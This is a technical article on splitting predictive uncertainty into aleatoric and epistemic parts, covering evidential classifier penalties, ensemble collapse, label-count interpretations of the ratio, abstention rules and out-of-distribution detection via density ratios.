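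Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training data that contain labels but no draws of the probabilities behind them. A loss can compare predicted probabilities with labels because labels are draws from the true probabilities. Estimating a second-order distribution in the same way would require draws of the probabilities themselves, but each input has only one true set of probabilities. They infer that learning a second-order distribution has to be Bayesian, with a prior that affects the answer.

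### A penalty fixes the total evidence

The usual countermeasure is a penalty, commonly λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat Dirichlet distribution. For log loss, we can find the best second-order distribution exactly.

Let q_k be the true probability of class k at some input and D(p) the density of the second-order distribution over the class probabilities p. The flat Dirichlet distribution has a constant density, so its contribution to the divergence is a constant that we can leave out. The expected loss at this input is then

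∫ D(p) [−Σ q_k ln p_k + λ ln D(p)] dp

Taking λ outside and combining the logarithms gives

λ ∫ D(p) ln [D(p) / Π p_k^(q_k/λ)] dp

where Π is the product over all classes. Apart from a constant factor, this product is the density of a Dirichlet distribution whose exponents α_k−1 equal q_k/λ. The integral is therefore the divergence between D and that distribution, plus a constant. A divergence is lowest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is

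α_k = 1 + q_k/λ

The true probabilities sum to 1, which gives

α₀ = K + 1/λ and E/A = 1/α₀ = λ/(1+Kλ)

With ten classes and λ = 0.1, α₀ is 20 and the variance ratio is 0.05. An input that certainly belongs to one class gets a parameter of 11 for that class and 1 for each of the other nine. An input that belongs to one class with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3 gets 8 and 4 for those classes and 1 for each of the other eight. Both sets add up to 20, so the ratio is the same for both inputs even though only the second is noisy.

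The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. Suppose the training data contain n labels for the same input, n_k of them for class k. The observed proportions n_k/n then replace q_k and also sum to 1, so α₀ is still 20. α₀ is also 20 if a network memorises a single label for each input.

Bayesian updating from the flat distribution would instead give α_k = 1 + n_k and α₀ = K + n. The two results agree if λ = 1/n. A λ of 0.1 therefore gives every familiar input the evidence of ten labels, whether the training data contain one similar example or a million. The results differ because Bayesian updating counts the prior once for all n labels, whereas the training loss adds the penalty for each label.

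Shen, Ryu and colleagues derived this optimum in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* and showed that it applies to several methods. The losses of Posterior Network and Natural Posterior Network are equivalent to the one above, although their inventors justified them differently. A later version of Prior Networks has the same kind of optimum on familiar inputs, with a target count that the practitioner chooses in place of 1/λ. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues has no such simple solution, but Shen and colleagues' general result shows that its target is also fixed regardless of sample size.

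The formula assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. It applies only to inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs the network extrapolates, so α₀ can still differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and detection scores can be good even if its value on familiar inputs is arbitrary.

The penalty also distorts A. The following table is for a ten-class problem and an input whose class is certain, so the true noise is zero.

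| λ | α₀ | E/A (variance) | Predicted probability of the correct class | A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.091 | 0.18 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.009 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

At λ = 0.1, the best possible network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.55 and attributes most of the remaining uncertainty to noise. Reducing λ makes both the prediction and A more accurate but drives E towards zero, so no value of λ makes all three accurate when data are scarce.

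### Vanishing too soon and never vanishing

Critics of evidential classifiers have made the seemingly contradictory complaints that E vanishes even with little data and that it does not vanish even with unlimited data. The formula accounts for both. E is zero at every sample size when λ = 0, and any fixed positive λ keeps it at a positive level that does not depend on the number of training examples. That level approaches zero as λ does, so a penalised network with a very small λ looks almost the same as an unpenalised one.

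In 2022, Bengs and colleagues claimed that too large a λ prevents the belief from converging on the truth, and that a very small positive λ still leads to complete certainty. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly treat the entropy of a point mass as 0, when it is −∞. A point mass has infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat distribution, so any positive λ rules out complete certainty. The second claim is therefore false, and the first holds for every positive λ, not only large ones.

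A simulation in the 2022 paper appears to conflict with this, because E shrank with more data. Bengs and colleagues tossed a simulated fair coin and found the belief that minimised a penalised squared-error loss. With λ = 0.1, the average entropy of that belief fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, compared with about 10 bits for a flat belief.

The likely reason is that the penalty entered the loss only once for the whole dataset of N tosses. The best belief would then have a variance of about λ/(2N), which matches the reported entropies for 100 and 1,000 tosses. Spreading one penalty over N tosses is like dividing λ by N, as Bayesian updating requires. Standard training instead applies the penalty to every example.

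Shen and colleagues tested that case on CIFAR-10. They trained four methods, including Posterior Network and Natural Posterior Network, on subsets of increasing size and measured the average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose with subset size, but E stayed almost constant. In the same four methods, the aleatoric term changed with λ, although the noise in the images stayed the same.

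Posterior Network's density-based pseudo-counts were meant to tie the evidence to the data. However, the loss still rewards an α₀ of K + 1/λ, and the encoder can move α₀ towards this value by rescaling the feature space.

### Comparison with retrained networks

A constant E is wrong only if the correct value varies. Jürgens and colleagues propose to define the correct value by retraining, as Jiménez and colleagues also did in regression. Jürgens and colleagues use the term "reference distribution" for the distribution of an ordinary network's predictions at one input across many training sets of the same size. An evidential network trained once should match this distribution. The reference depends on the network architecture and the optimiser, so it is not an absolute truth.

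Their simulation had two classes and a single input feature x, sampled between 0 and 0.5. The probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), so it ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 and the labels were very noisy. They retrained an ordinary network on 100 simulated training sets to obtain the reference, then compared this reference with evidential networks of the same size trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

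Without a penalty, the outer loss gave extremely narrow 95 percent intervals around the predicted probability. With λ = 0.01 the intervals widened but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues also measured the average distance to the reference for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. No value brought the learned distribution close to the reference, with or without nearby data.

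By the formula, α₀ should be 102 at every familiar input for two classes and λ = 0.01. Where the true probability is 0.5, the 95 percent interval should run from about 0.40 to 0.60 for all three training sets, whereas the reference should narrow as the data increase. A different λ would change the interval's width, but the width would still not depend on the amount of data.

Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. Their theorem about it is fairly weak. It only establishes that, for some λ and some input, the network misses the reference, which leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could match it. For log loss, however, the formula shows that one value of λ can match at most one level of evidence, so it cannot suit both densely and sparsely sampled regions.

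They think the estimates can still help detect unfamiliar inputs, since this only requires E to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. They suspect that evidential networks succeed at this because the networks' scores partly reflect how common an input's features are.

### Ensembles and wide networks

Sampled methods have no λ of this kind, but E can also collapse in them. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2025) shows this with an ensemble whose members are ensembles.

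Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the means predicted by individual networks also have a variance of 1, so A and E are both 1. If we combine the networks into groups of four, average the forecasts in each group, and treat the groups as the members of a new ensemble, the variance of the members' means falls to 1/4. The total variance is still 2, so A rises to 1.75 and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.14, although the networks and the data are the same.

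The disagreement has moved from E to A. Kirsch expresses this with an identity for mutual information, in which the disagreement among all networks equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within groups. A calculation that uses only the group forecasts counts the within-group disagreement as noise. As the groups grow, their averages converge and E approaches zero, even far from the training data.

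Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, treating them first as 24 single networks and then in larger groups, up to two groups of twelve. On photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not seen in training, mutual information shifted towards lower values as the groups grew.

The same thing may happen inside a single large network. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST digits, widening the hidden layers each time. The table shows the average mutual information on digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing that the networks had not seen.

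| Width relative to the smallest | Accuracy on digits | E on digits | E on clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 98.59% | 0.023 | 0.192 |
| 8 | 98.53% | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| 32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| 128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 |

E on clothing fell by about half, although wider layers provide no information about clothing. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath observed this pattern in 2024 and named it the "epistemic uncertainty hole", but left the explanation to later work. This drop is surprising because Bengs and colleagues had argued that a more flexible model should have a higher E, since more of its possible predictions are compatible with the same data.

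Kirsch hypothesises that a wide layer averages the contributions of many units, so each network already behaves like an ensemble, and an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles. He also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which networks with different random initialisations converge to the same function, provided their initial outputs are close to zero. Otherwise, some disagreement remains. He accepts that other causes could produce the same pattern.

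To test this, Kirsch tried to recover the hidden disagreement from one trained network of relative width 64. He searched for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified digits well, and treated them as an ensemble. Their average mutual information on digits was 0.015, compared with 0.010 for ten separately trained networks of that width. On clothing it was only 0.086, below the 0.114 of the separately trained networks and far below the 0.192 of the narrower ones. So a single network contains some usable disagreement, but the method did not restore the disagreement lost by widening the layers.

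With large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch skipped the search and used each classifier's predictions for separate parts of an image as the ensemble. He describes the results as mixed. These predictions can also disagree only because the parts show different things, and that disagreement is weak evidence of how much the model knows.

### When a small epistemic term is correct

A low E can be correct. After 400 readings of the noisy thermometer, for example, E is 1/400 of A. The low values on MNIST digits in Kirsch's experiment may be largely correct too, since the training set contains tens of thousands of digits and the networks classify about 98 percent of new ones correctly. His results on clothing are better evidence of a collapse, because the networks were not trained on any images of clothing.

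We cannot tell these cases apart by the size of the ratio. With ten classes, a ratio of about 0.0001 could come from Bayesian updating on 10,000 labels for the same kind of input, or from an evidential classifier with λ = 0.0001 trained on very few labels. To distinguish them, we can add training examples while keeping all settings fixed. If E falls, it is at least responding to data. If E stays constant but moves when we change only λ, the penalty sets its value.

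For ensembles, the corresponding settings are the width of the networks and how we group them. Regrouping changes neither the networks nor the data, so any resulting fall in E is an artefact.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest fix is to reduce λ as the training set grows, since λ = 1/n reproduces the Bayesian count for n labels at the same input. Bengs and colleagues mention this option but object that it again controls the uncertainty from outside. For a network, n would also have to be the number of training examples that resemble the current input, which varies between inputs and isn't known in advance. Dividing λ by the size of the whole dataset would treat every example as relevant to every input and make E far too small.

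Softening the labels does not help by itself. Suppose a label gives the correct class probability 0.91 and the nine others 0.01 each, instead of 1 and 0. With λ = 0.1, the best parameters are 10.1 for the correct class and 1.1 for each other class. They still sum to 20, so the ratio remains 0.05. Without a penalty, the belief still collapses to a point, but at a less extreme prediction. Softened labels shift the mean but carry no information about the spread, because the loss still scores each label separately.

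Shen and colleagues instead supply the missing level of data. They train 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a different random 80 percent of the training set, which gives 100 lists of class probabilities for any input. They then distill these classifiers into a single evidential network by training it to output the Dirichlet distribution that makes the lists most probable. If the lists differ, the best α₀ is finite, and it is higher the more closely they agree.

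This also avoids the obstacle in the scoring-rule argument, which concerns losses that compare a belief with a label. Shen and colleagues therefore think the argument has limited relevance. They are right about distillation, where the target is itself a second-order distribution, but the argument still applies to the standard losses because they compare a belief with one label at a time.

On CIFAR-10, the distilled network's E fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike the E of the four methods tested earlier. Prediction takes only one pass through one network, but training requires 100 additional networks.

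Subsets that each contain 80 percent of the data overlap heavily, which can still make the estimate of E too small. For the noisy thermometer, the averages of random sets of 320 readings would scatter around the average of all 400 with a variance of 0.0025. This variance shrinks at the right rate as readings are added, but it is only a quarter of E, which is 0.01. For a simple average, we could multiply by four or draw 400 readings with replacement, as the standard bootstrap does. The right correction for neural networks is less clear, because random initialisation adds to the spread.

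Older distillation methods take their targets from networks that differ only in their random initialisation, or from dropout predictions of a single network, so the spread of the targets reflects the randomness of training rather than the choice of data. Any distilled network can only reproduce the disagreement in its targets. If the original networks agree too much because they are very wide, it will learn an E that is too small. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones as the data grow. Kirsch's results on clothing suggest that assuming disagreement on unfamiliar inputs becomes less safe as networks get wider.

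## When the ratio carries information

The ratio E/A has a clear meaning if the second-order distribution is a true posterior, obtained by applying Bayes' rule to a prior and real observations. The ratio is then 1/ν in regression and 1/α₀ in classification, where ν and α₀ are pseudo-counts that rise by 1 with each real observation. The epistemic share, 1/(ν+1) or 1/(α₀+1), is the fraction of epistemic variance that one more label at the same input would remove on average.

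### What one more label removes

To derive this, let μ be the unknown mean of the outcome y, m its current estimate and n the pseudo-count. In regression, m is γ and n is ν. In classification, y is 1 if the outcome belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, so μ is the class probability p_k, m is α_k/α₀ and n is α₀. In both cases, Bayes' rule averages the old estimate, with weight n, and the new label, with weight 1:

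m → (nm + y)/(n+1)

The label therefore moves the estimate by (y−m)/(n+1). The law of total variance, applied to μ, gives

Var[μ] = E[Var[μ|y]] + Var[E[μ|y]]

The left-hand side is E before the label, and the first term on the right is the average E after it. The last term, the variance of the updated estimate, is therefore the amount that the label removes on average. Since y has variance A + E and A = nE,

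Var[E[μ|y]] = (A+E)/(n+1)² = (n+1)E/(n+1)² = E/(n+1)

With ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, E is 1. One more label lowers E to 0.8 on average, while the average of A stays at 4. A single label can still raise E, as the outcome of 7 did earlier. This happens when the label is more than 3.35 units from the predicted value, which the observer should expect about 12 percent of the time.

After j more labels, the average E is n/(n+j) of its original value. Halving E therefore takes n more labels, and n equals the ratio A/E. This means 400 more readings with the noisy thermometer and one more with the precise thermometer.

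For other second-order distributions, the epistemic share is a lower bound on the fraction of E that one label removes on average, because the best linear estimate of μ from y removes E/(A+E) of the variance. With two possible outcomes, every estimate is linear in y, so the share again equals the fraction removed. For example, the equal mixture of Dirichlet(19,1) and Dirichlet(1,19) has an E/A ratio of 4.5, so one label removes 82 percent of E on average, although each component has a pseudo-count of 20. With entropies, the share and the fraction removed are only approximately equal. For the flat belief about a coin, the share is 28 percent and one toss removes 29 percent.

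All these averages rely on the observer's own forecast of the next label. Suppose the actual outcomes in the regression example have a mean squared distance of 20 from the predicted value instead of 5. One more label would then raise E from 1 to 1.28 on average, but the ratio would still fall to 0.2.

A network also learns about the outcome at one input from labels at other inputs, and linear regression is the simplest example. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to outcomes at the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with the same known noise variance A everywhere and no prior knowledge of the slope. The slope has variance A/(1²+2²+3²) = A/14, so at an input x, E is Ax²/14 and the ratio E/A is x²/14. The ratio is 0.07 at x = 1 and 7.1 at x = 10, far from the data. It depends only on x and the training inputs, and one more label at x again reduces E by exactly the fraction E/(A + E).

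*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger Gaussian model of this kind, with noise that varies between inputs but is known. In such a model, the mutual information between a new label and the parameters is ½ ln(1 + E/A). This depends only on the ratio and increases with it, so the single label that is most informative about the parameters is at the input with the highest ratio. The label that improves the predictions most may be at a different input, because that also depends on how much the label improves predictions at other inputs.

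### Conditions for a learned ratio

A ratio from a trained network has this meaning only if the aleatoric and epistemic terms have the same units and add up to the total uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives matching total, aleatoric and epistemic terms for each of several losses. Both terms in a ratio should come from the same loss, and the ratio still depends on which loss is used.

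In an example from Paplhám and colleagues, a picture shows a cat with probability 0.9, and a two-class classifier predicts a cat with probability 0.55. The best possible predictor would assign 0.9 and still have some expected loss, which is the noise. The classifier's regret is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the noise.

| Loss | Noise | Regret | Regret/noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.325 | 0.293 | 0.90 |
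| Brier loss | 0.180 | 0.245 | 1.36 |
| Wrong labels only | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

Some methods do not provide matching terms. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses the entropy of the predicted classes for A and a negative log-density of the input's features for E. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) note in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the density term is usually much larger, so the sum of the two is a poor measure of total uncertainty. The ratio of the two terms also cannot be interpreted as a number of labels.

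The data must also determine each term. In the original regression loss, the penalty determines ν instead, and in an evidential classifier, a fixed penalty weight sets α₀. Ensembles have no such penalty on the second-order distribution, but their terms can still be wrong for another reason, which Jiménez and colleagues describe. A network that learns a noise variance fits it to the distance between its predictions and the outcomes, so it counts any systematic error in the predictions as noise.

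Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and the members of an ensemble share an error of 0.3, with a variance of only 0.01 between their predictions. The learned A is then about 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10, E is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.1. If we counted the shared error as lack of knowledge, E would be 0.10, A would be 0.01 and the ratio would be 10. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern on their simulated curve, in a region where regularisation kept an ensemble from following the rapid oscillations. The ensemble overestimated the near-zero noise there and had a low E even though its predictions were clearly wrong.

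The pseudo-count must also change with the sample size. By the derivation above, n more labels at an input should roughly halve E there. An evidential classifier whose penalty fixes α₀ at 20 fails this check, because the predicted number of labels needed to halve E stays at 20 however many we add.

Finally, neither term should be close to zero. If E is 1 and an estimate of A changes from 0.002 to 0.001, the ratio rises from 500 to 1,000, while the share only moves from 0.998 to 0.999. A few inputs with hardly any noise can also dominate the average ratio. Three inputs with ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 1,000 have an average ratio of 333 but an average share of 0.42. Adding a small constant to A prevents division by zero, but the constant then largely determines the ratio wherever A is smaller than it.

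The share is therefore safer to average or plot, but it cannot supply information that the ratio lacks. Along the path of equal likelihood in evidential regression, the share falls from 0.99 at ν = 0.01 to 0.01 at ν = 100, so it is as arbitrary as the ratio. When E is close to zero, the share and the ratio are almost equal, so using the share does not reduce the relative error in E.

### Ratios and expected errors

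Even a ratio that meets all these conditions does not measure how wrong a prediction is likely to be, as the example of the two thermometers showed. The table below compares three inputs under squared error. The last column is the variance that one more label would remove on average, E²/(A+E).

| Input | A | E | Expected squared error | E/A | Removed by one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise, little data | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.013 |
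| Much noise, little data | 100 | 50 | 150 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| Much noise, much data | 200 | 0.01 | 200.01 | 0.00005 | under 0.001 |

The input with the highest ratio has by far the smallest expected error. Labeling it would remove two-thirds of its E, but E is already very small there. Labeling the input with a ratio of 0.5 would reduce the total squared error more.

Paplhám and colleagues derive the best rule for a model that may abstain. The coverage of a rule is the fraction of inputs on which the model makes a prediction, its risk is the average expected loss on those inputs, and its regret is the average regret on them. Suppose an operator wants the highest coverage with a risk of at most r and a regret of at most g. Their Theorem 1 states that every optimal rule accepts an input exactly when

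(1−λ)A + λE ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some λ between 1/2 and 1. (Here λ is a weight between the two terms, not the weight of a penalty.) The same family contains the optimal rules for minimising risk or regret at a required coverage.

We can see why by giving each limit a nonnegative multiplier, a for risk and b for regret. Accepting an input adds one unit of coverage and a penalty of a(A+E−r) + b(E−g). This is worthwhile if the penalty is below 1, that is, if aA + (a+b)E is below a constant. Dividing by 2a+b makes the two weights sum to 1. The weight on E, λ, is then at least 1/2, because E counts towards both limits and A only towards risk. If only the risk limit matters, λ is 1/2 and the rule puts a threshold on total uncertainty. If only the regret limit matters, λ is 1 and the rule depends only on E.

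The choice of λ can change which input is rejected first. Paplhám and colleagues compare an ambiguous picture, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, with a clear picture of a cat. The classifier correctly gives each class a probability of 0.5 for the ambiguous picture, but gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55 for the clear one. Under log loss, A is 0.69 and E is 0 for the ambiguous picture, while A is 0 and E is 0.60 for the clear one. A rule based on total uncertainty rejects the ambiguous picture first, but the clear picture is rejected first once λ exceeds about 0.54.

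A cut-off on the ratio does not belong to this family, because E/A ≤ c is the same as E − cA ≤ 0, which gives A a negative weight. More noise therefore makes an input more acceptable. With c = 1, the rule rejects the first input in the table, which has an expected squared error of 0.03, and accepts the other two, which have errors of 150 and 200. If the noise is the same everywhere, the ratio and every rule in the family rank inputs by E, so a cut-off on the ratio is as good as any.

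The theorem assumes that the average risk and regret are finite and that the scores have no ties. Ties are common under a loss that only counts wrong labels, because the regret is zero wherever the classifier picks the most probable class. The best rule may then have to accept a random fraction of the tied inputs.

The theorem applies to the true A and E. With learned estimates, a negative weight on A can help if noise has leaked into the estimate of E. For example, if a network outputs E + 0.1A as its estimate of E, subtracting 0.1A corrects it. But a cut-off of c on the ratio subtracts cA, and c is unrelated to the size of the leak.

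### Correlated estimates

The ratio can add information only if the two learned terms differ in more than scale. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this for twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, including ensembles, dropout and two evidential classifiers. They trained each method on ImageNet, applied the entropy split to the test images and calculated the rank correlation between A and E, which is 1 if both terms rank the images identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them.

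They conclude that the two estimates capture the same kind of uncertainty. They accept that some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the ImageNet training data. To estimate how much correlation is inevitable, they compared human annotators' disagreement about each image with the models' epistemic terms and found correlations of at most 0.45. The entropy of an ordinary classifier also had a correlation of only 0.15 with the score of a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the class averages. They therefore attribute the high correlations to the decomposition formulas, not the images.

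Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true terms can also be strongly correlated if a classifier makes most of its errors on ambiguous images. They approximated the true class probabilities of the CIFAR-10 test images with about fifty human labels per image, then calculated the noise and the regret directly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.87 (the median across methods). On eight other image datasets, with classifiers trained on one label per image, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.68.

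The reply is convincing for CIFAR-10, where the correlation of 0.88 between the estimates is about what accurate estimates would produce, but it is inconclusive for ImageNet. The figures of 0.45 and 0.87 also measure different things, because regret includes errors that all plausible models share, while the epistemic terms of Mucsányi and colleagues only measure how much the models disagree.

A low correlation between A and E doesn't show that a decomposition is good either. Paplhám and colleagues measured how close each method's best weighted sums of A and E came to the optimal rules of their theorem, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. On CIFAR-10, an evidential classifier had a correlation of 0.999 between A and E and by far the best score, 0.06. Natural Posterior Network had a correlation of −0.63 and a score of 0.28, close to the median. But the true risk and the regret rank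 these images almost identically, so a method needs only one good uncertainty estimate to score well, and splitting it correctly can hardly improve the score.

Two of the other datasets are more informative because risk and regret clearly differ there. For the median method, combining both estimates improved the score by only 4 and 9 percent over the best single estimate. The combined scores, 0.40 and 0.28, were still far from optimal, even though the researchers had chosen the weights on the test images. This supports Mucsányi and colleagues' conclusion that current methods hardly separate the two terms, although the correlations alone do not prove it.

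When A and E have a near-perfect rank correlation, their ratio is constant if E is a fixed fraction of A. If E rises faster or slower than A, the ratio varies but is almost a function of A, and any other information in it comes from small deviations that are hard to distinguish from estimation error. For example, when an evidential classifier gives evidence to only one class, A, E and 1/α₀ all fall as that evidence grows beyond about one unit, so the ratio ranks the inputs just as A does.

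### Conflicting definitions

Some critics doubt that there is a correct split to estimate. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, collect seven definitions of the two terms and argue that they contradict each other even in toy examples. One example is the trick coin with either two heads or two tails. E is at its maximum if it measures disagreement between plausible models, but they argue that it should be close to zero if it measures how many models remain plausible, because only two are left. If E measures distance from the training data, the belief alone does not determine it.

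The case for an E near zero is overstated, since the properties that Wimmer and colleagues proposed conflict for the trick coin. The disagreement still matters for the ratio E/A. With variances, the coin has an A of 0 and an E of 0.25, so the ratio is infinite. If E were nearly zero, the ratio would be close to 0/0.

Definitions of A also conflict. Suppose the outcome is x² with no noise, for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we fit a straight line to unlimited data. The best line is flat and has a mean squared error of 0.089. Under one definition, A is the uncertainty that remains with the best model in the chosen class, so A is 0.089, E is 0 and the ratio is 0. Under another, A is only the noise in the outcome at each input, so A is 0, the misfit belongs to E and the ratio is infinite. Hüllermeier and Waegeman avoided this ambiguity by fixing the class of models in advance, but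 practitioners can usually choose a more flexible model, which makes the misfit reducible.

Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that whether uncertainty is reducible can change during use. When a user asks a chatbot an ambiguous question, the ambiguity is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer at once, but reducible if it can ask what the user meant. They conclude that the split does not suit such conversations but accept that it remains useful in more structured tasks.

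*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes the contradictions to researchers using "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities, without separating a model's uncertainty from its actual performance or from the spread of the data. The paper proposes starting from a decision and its loss, and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action under the model's current beliefs. This again leads to variance or entropy, depending on the loss. The reducible part is the average amount by which more data would lower this expected loss.

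This definition requires a loss, a learning method and a plan for collecting data, but no second-order distribution. It also shows that mutual information, the usual epistemic term, is only the observer's estimate of the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring, averaged over the possibilities the observer considers. If a coin is fair but the observer starts with a flat belief about its bias, mutual information is 0.28 bits. Unlimited tosses would leave the total entropy at 1 bit, so the actual reduction is zero.

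Bickford Smith and colleagues measured the error of this estimate in simple models with exact Bayesian updating, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The error could be large with few observations and disappeared as they accumulated. Mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. This fits the single-label results above, where the ratio also describes the next step rather than the long run.

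They recommend replacing the aleatoric–epistemic view altogether and testing models against outside data, since a model's own uncertainty does not show whether its beliefs are right. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) instead includes the comparison with outside data in the decomposition, as a separate bias term. In the ensemble example with a shared error of 0.3, this term would contain the 0.09 that otherwise counts as noise. With less noise and the same E, the ratio would rise from 0.1 to 1.

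## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs assigns each input a score, and the epistemic term and its ratio to the aleatoric term are obvious candidates. The operator computes the score on held-out familiar data and sets a threshold, for example at the 95th percentile. The system then flags every input that scores above the threshold. At the 95th percentile, it will wrongly flag about 5 percent of familiar inputs, while the share of unfamiliar inputs it catches depends on which score is used. AUROC summarises the trade-off between false alarms and detections over all thresholds.

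The share of a detector's alarms that are false depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose a detector catches 60 percent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones, and one input in a hundred is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 60 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so about nine in ten alarms are false. Benchmarks often test with equal numbers of both kinds, and there fewer than one in ten of the same detector's alarms would be false.

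### Scores that include noise

Vacuity (K/α₀) and 1/ν depend only on the pseudo-count, so they rank inputs in the same order as the variance ratio E/A. Other scores also depend on the noise. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs receives a blurred picture of a kind common in its training data and splits its evidence evenly. It then receives a picture of a fox, which was not in the training data, and outputs a small amount of evidence for "dog".

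| Score | Blurred familiar picture, (10, 10) | Fox, (9, 1) | Higher for the fox? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 0.10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.024 | 0.042 | Yes |
| Epistemic variance | 0.024 | 0.016 | No |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 | No |

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty. For a Dirichlet distribution, it depends only on the mean and not on the amount of evidence. Epistemic variance depends on both the mean and the amount of evidence, and for this pair the even split outweighs the difference in evidence. Mutual information ranks the pair correctly, but it also depends on the mean, and it failed badly on the noisy digits of Malinin and Gales.

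The same happens in regression, where E is A/ν. A noisy familiar input with A = 100 and ν = 50 has an E of 2, while an unfamiliar input with A = 0.5 and ν = 1 has an E of 0.5. The score 1/ν ranks the unfamiliar input higher, at 1 compared with 0.02, but it is only as reliable as the ν that the network predicts.

### Evidence away from the training data

The training loss has no term for inputs away from the data, so the pseudo-count there depends on how the network extrapolates, as it did on the cubic problem. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the data in any one direction, each raw output of such a network becomes a linear function of distance. Some evidential classifiers use the exponential of a class's raw output as the evidence for that class. The total evidence then grows without limit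 if the raw output rises with distance for even one class. It shrinks towards zero only if the raw outputs fall for every class, which ordinary training does not reward.

Classifiers can also be overconfident closer to the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) found that a classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy on features from driving scenes was overconfident wherever training examples were scarce.

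Prior Networks address the problem by training on OOD examples, while Posterior Networks derive the pseudo-counts from an estimated density. Comparing each method with the best possible detector shows what it leaves out.

### The density ratio

Let p_id(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x and p_ood(x) the density of unfamiliar ones. Paplhám and colleagues point out that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the optimal score is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x). Flagging inputs of a given kind adds false alarms in proportion to p_id and catches unfamiliar inputs in proportion to p_ood. Flagging the inputs with the highest ratio first therefore catches the most unfamiliar inputs for a fixed rate of false alarms.

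Suppose there are only three kinds of input.

| Kind | Share of familiar inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 0.14 |
| B | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| C | 5% | 60% | 12 |

Flagging C catches 60 percent of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the familiar ones. Flagging both C and B catches 90 percent of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 30 percent of the familiar ones. Ranking C first and B second gives an AUROC of 0.87. No other score can exceed that, because some familiar and unfamiliar inputs are indistinguishable.

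A density-based pseudo-count uses only p_id. It ranks inputs optimally if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the feature space, but they may not be. An input with p_id = 0.01 and p_ood = 0.001 has a ratio p_ood/p_id of 0.1, while one with p_id = 0.1 and p_ood = 0.2 has a ratio of 2, so the input with the lower p_id is less likely to be out-of-distribution. Hölle and colleagues add that density estimates are particularly unreliable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar features. Stretching the feature space changes the density and the pseudo-counts, but not the ratio, because both densities change by the same factor.

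OOD training examples do provide information about p_ood, but only for the kinds of unfamiliar input that the practitioner thought of. Hölle and colleagues use such examples to estimate the ratio directly. They paste objects from another dataset into driving scenes and train a classifier to separate the features of these objects from familiar ones. If both groups are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

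p_ood(x)/p_id(x) = P(unfamiliar | x)/P(familiar | x)

The classifier's odds therefore estimate the ratio without an estimate of either density.

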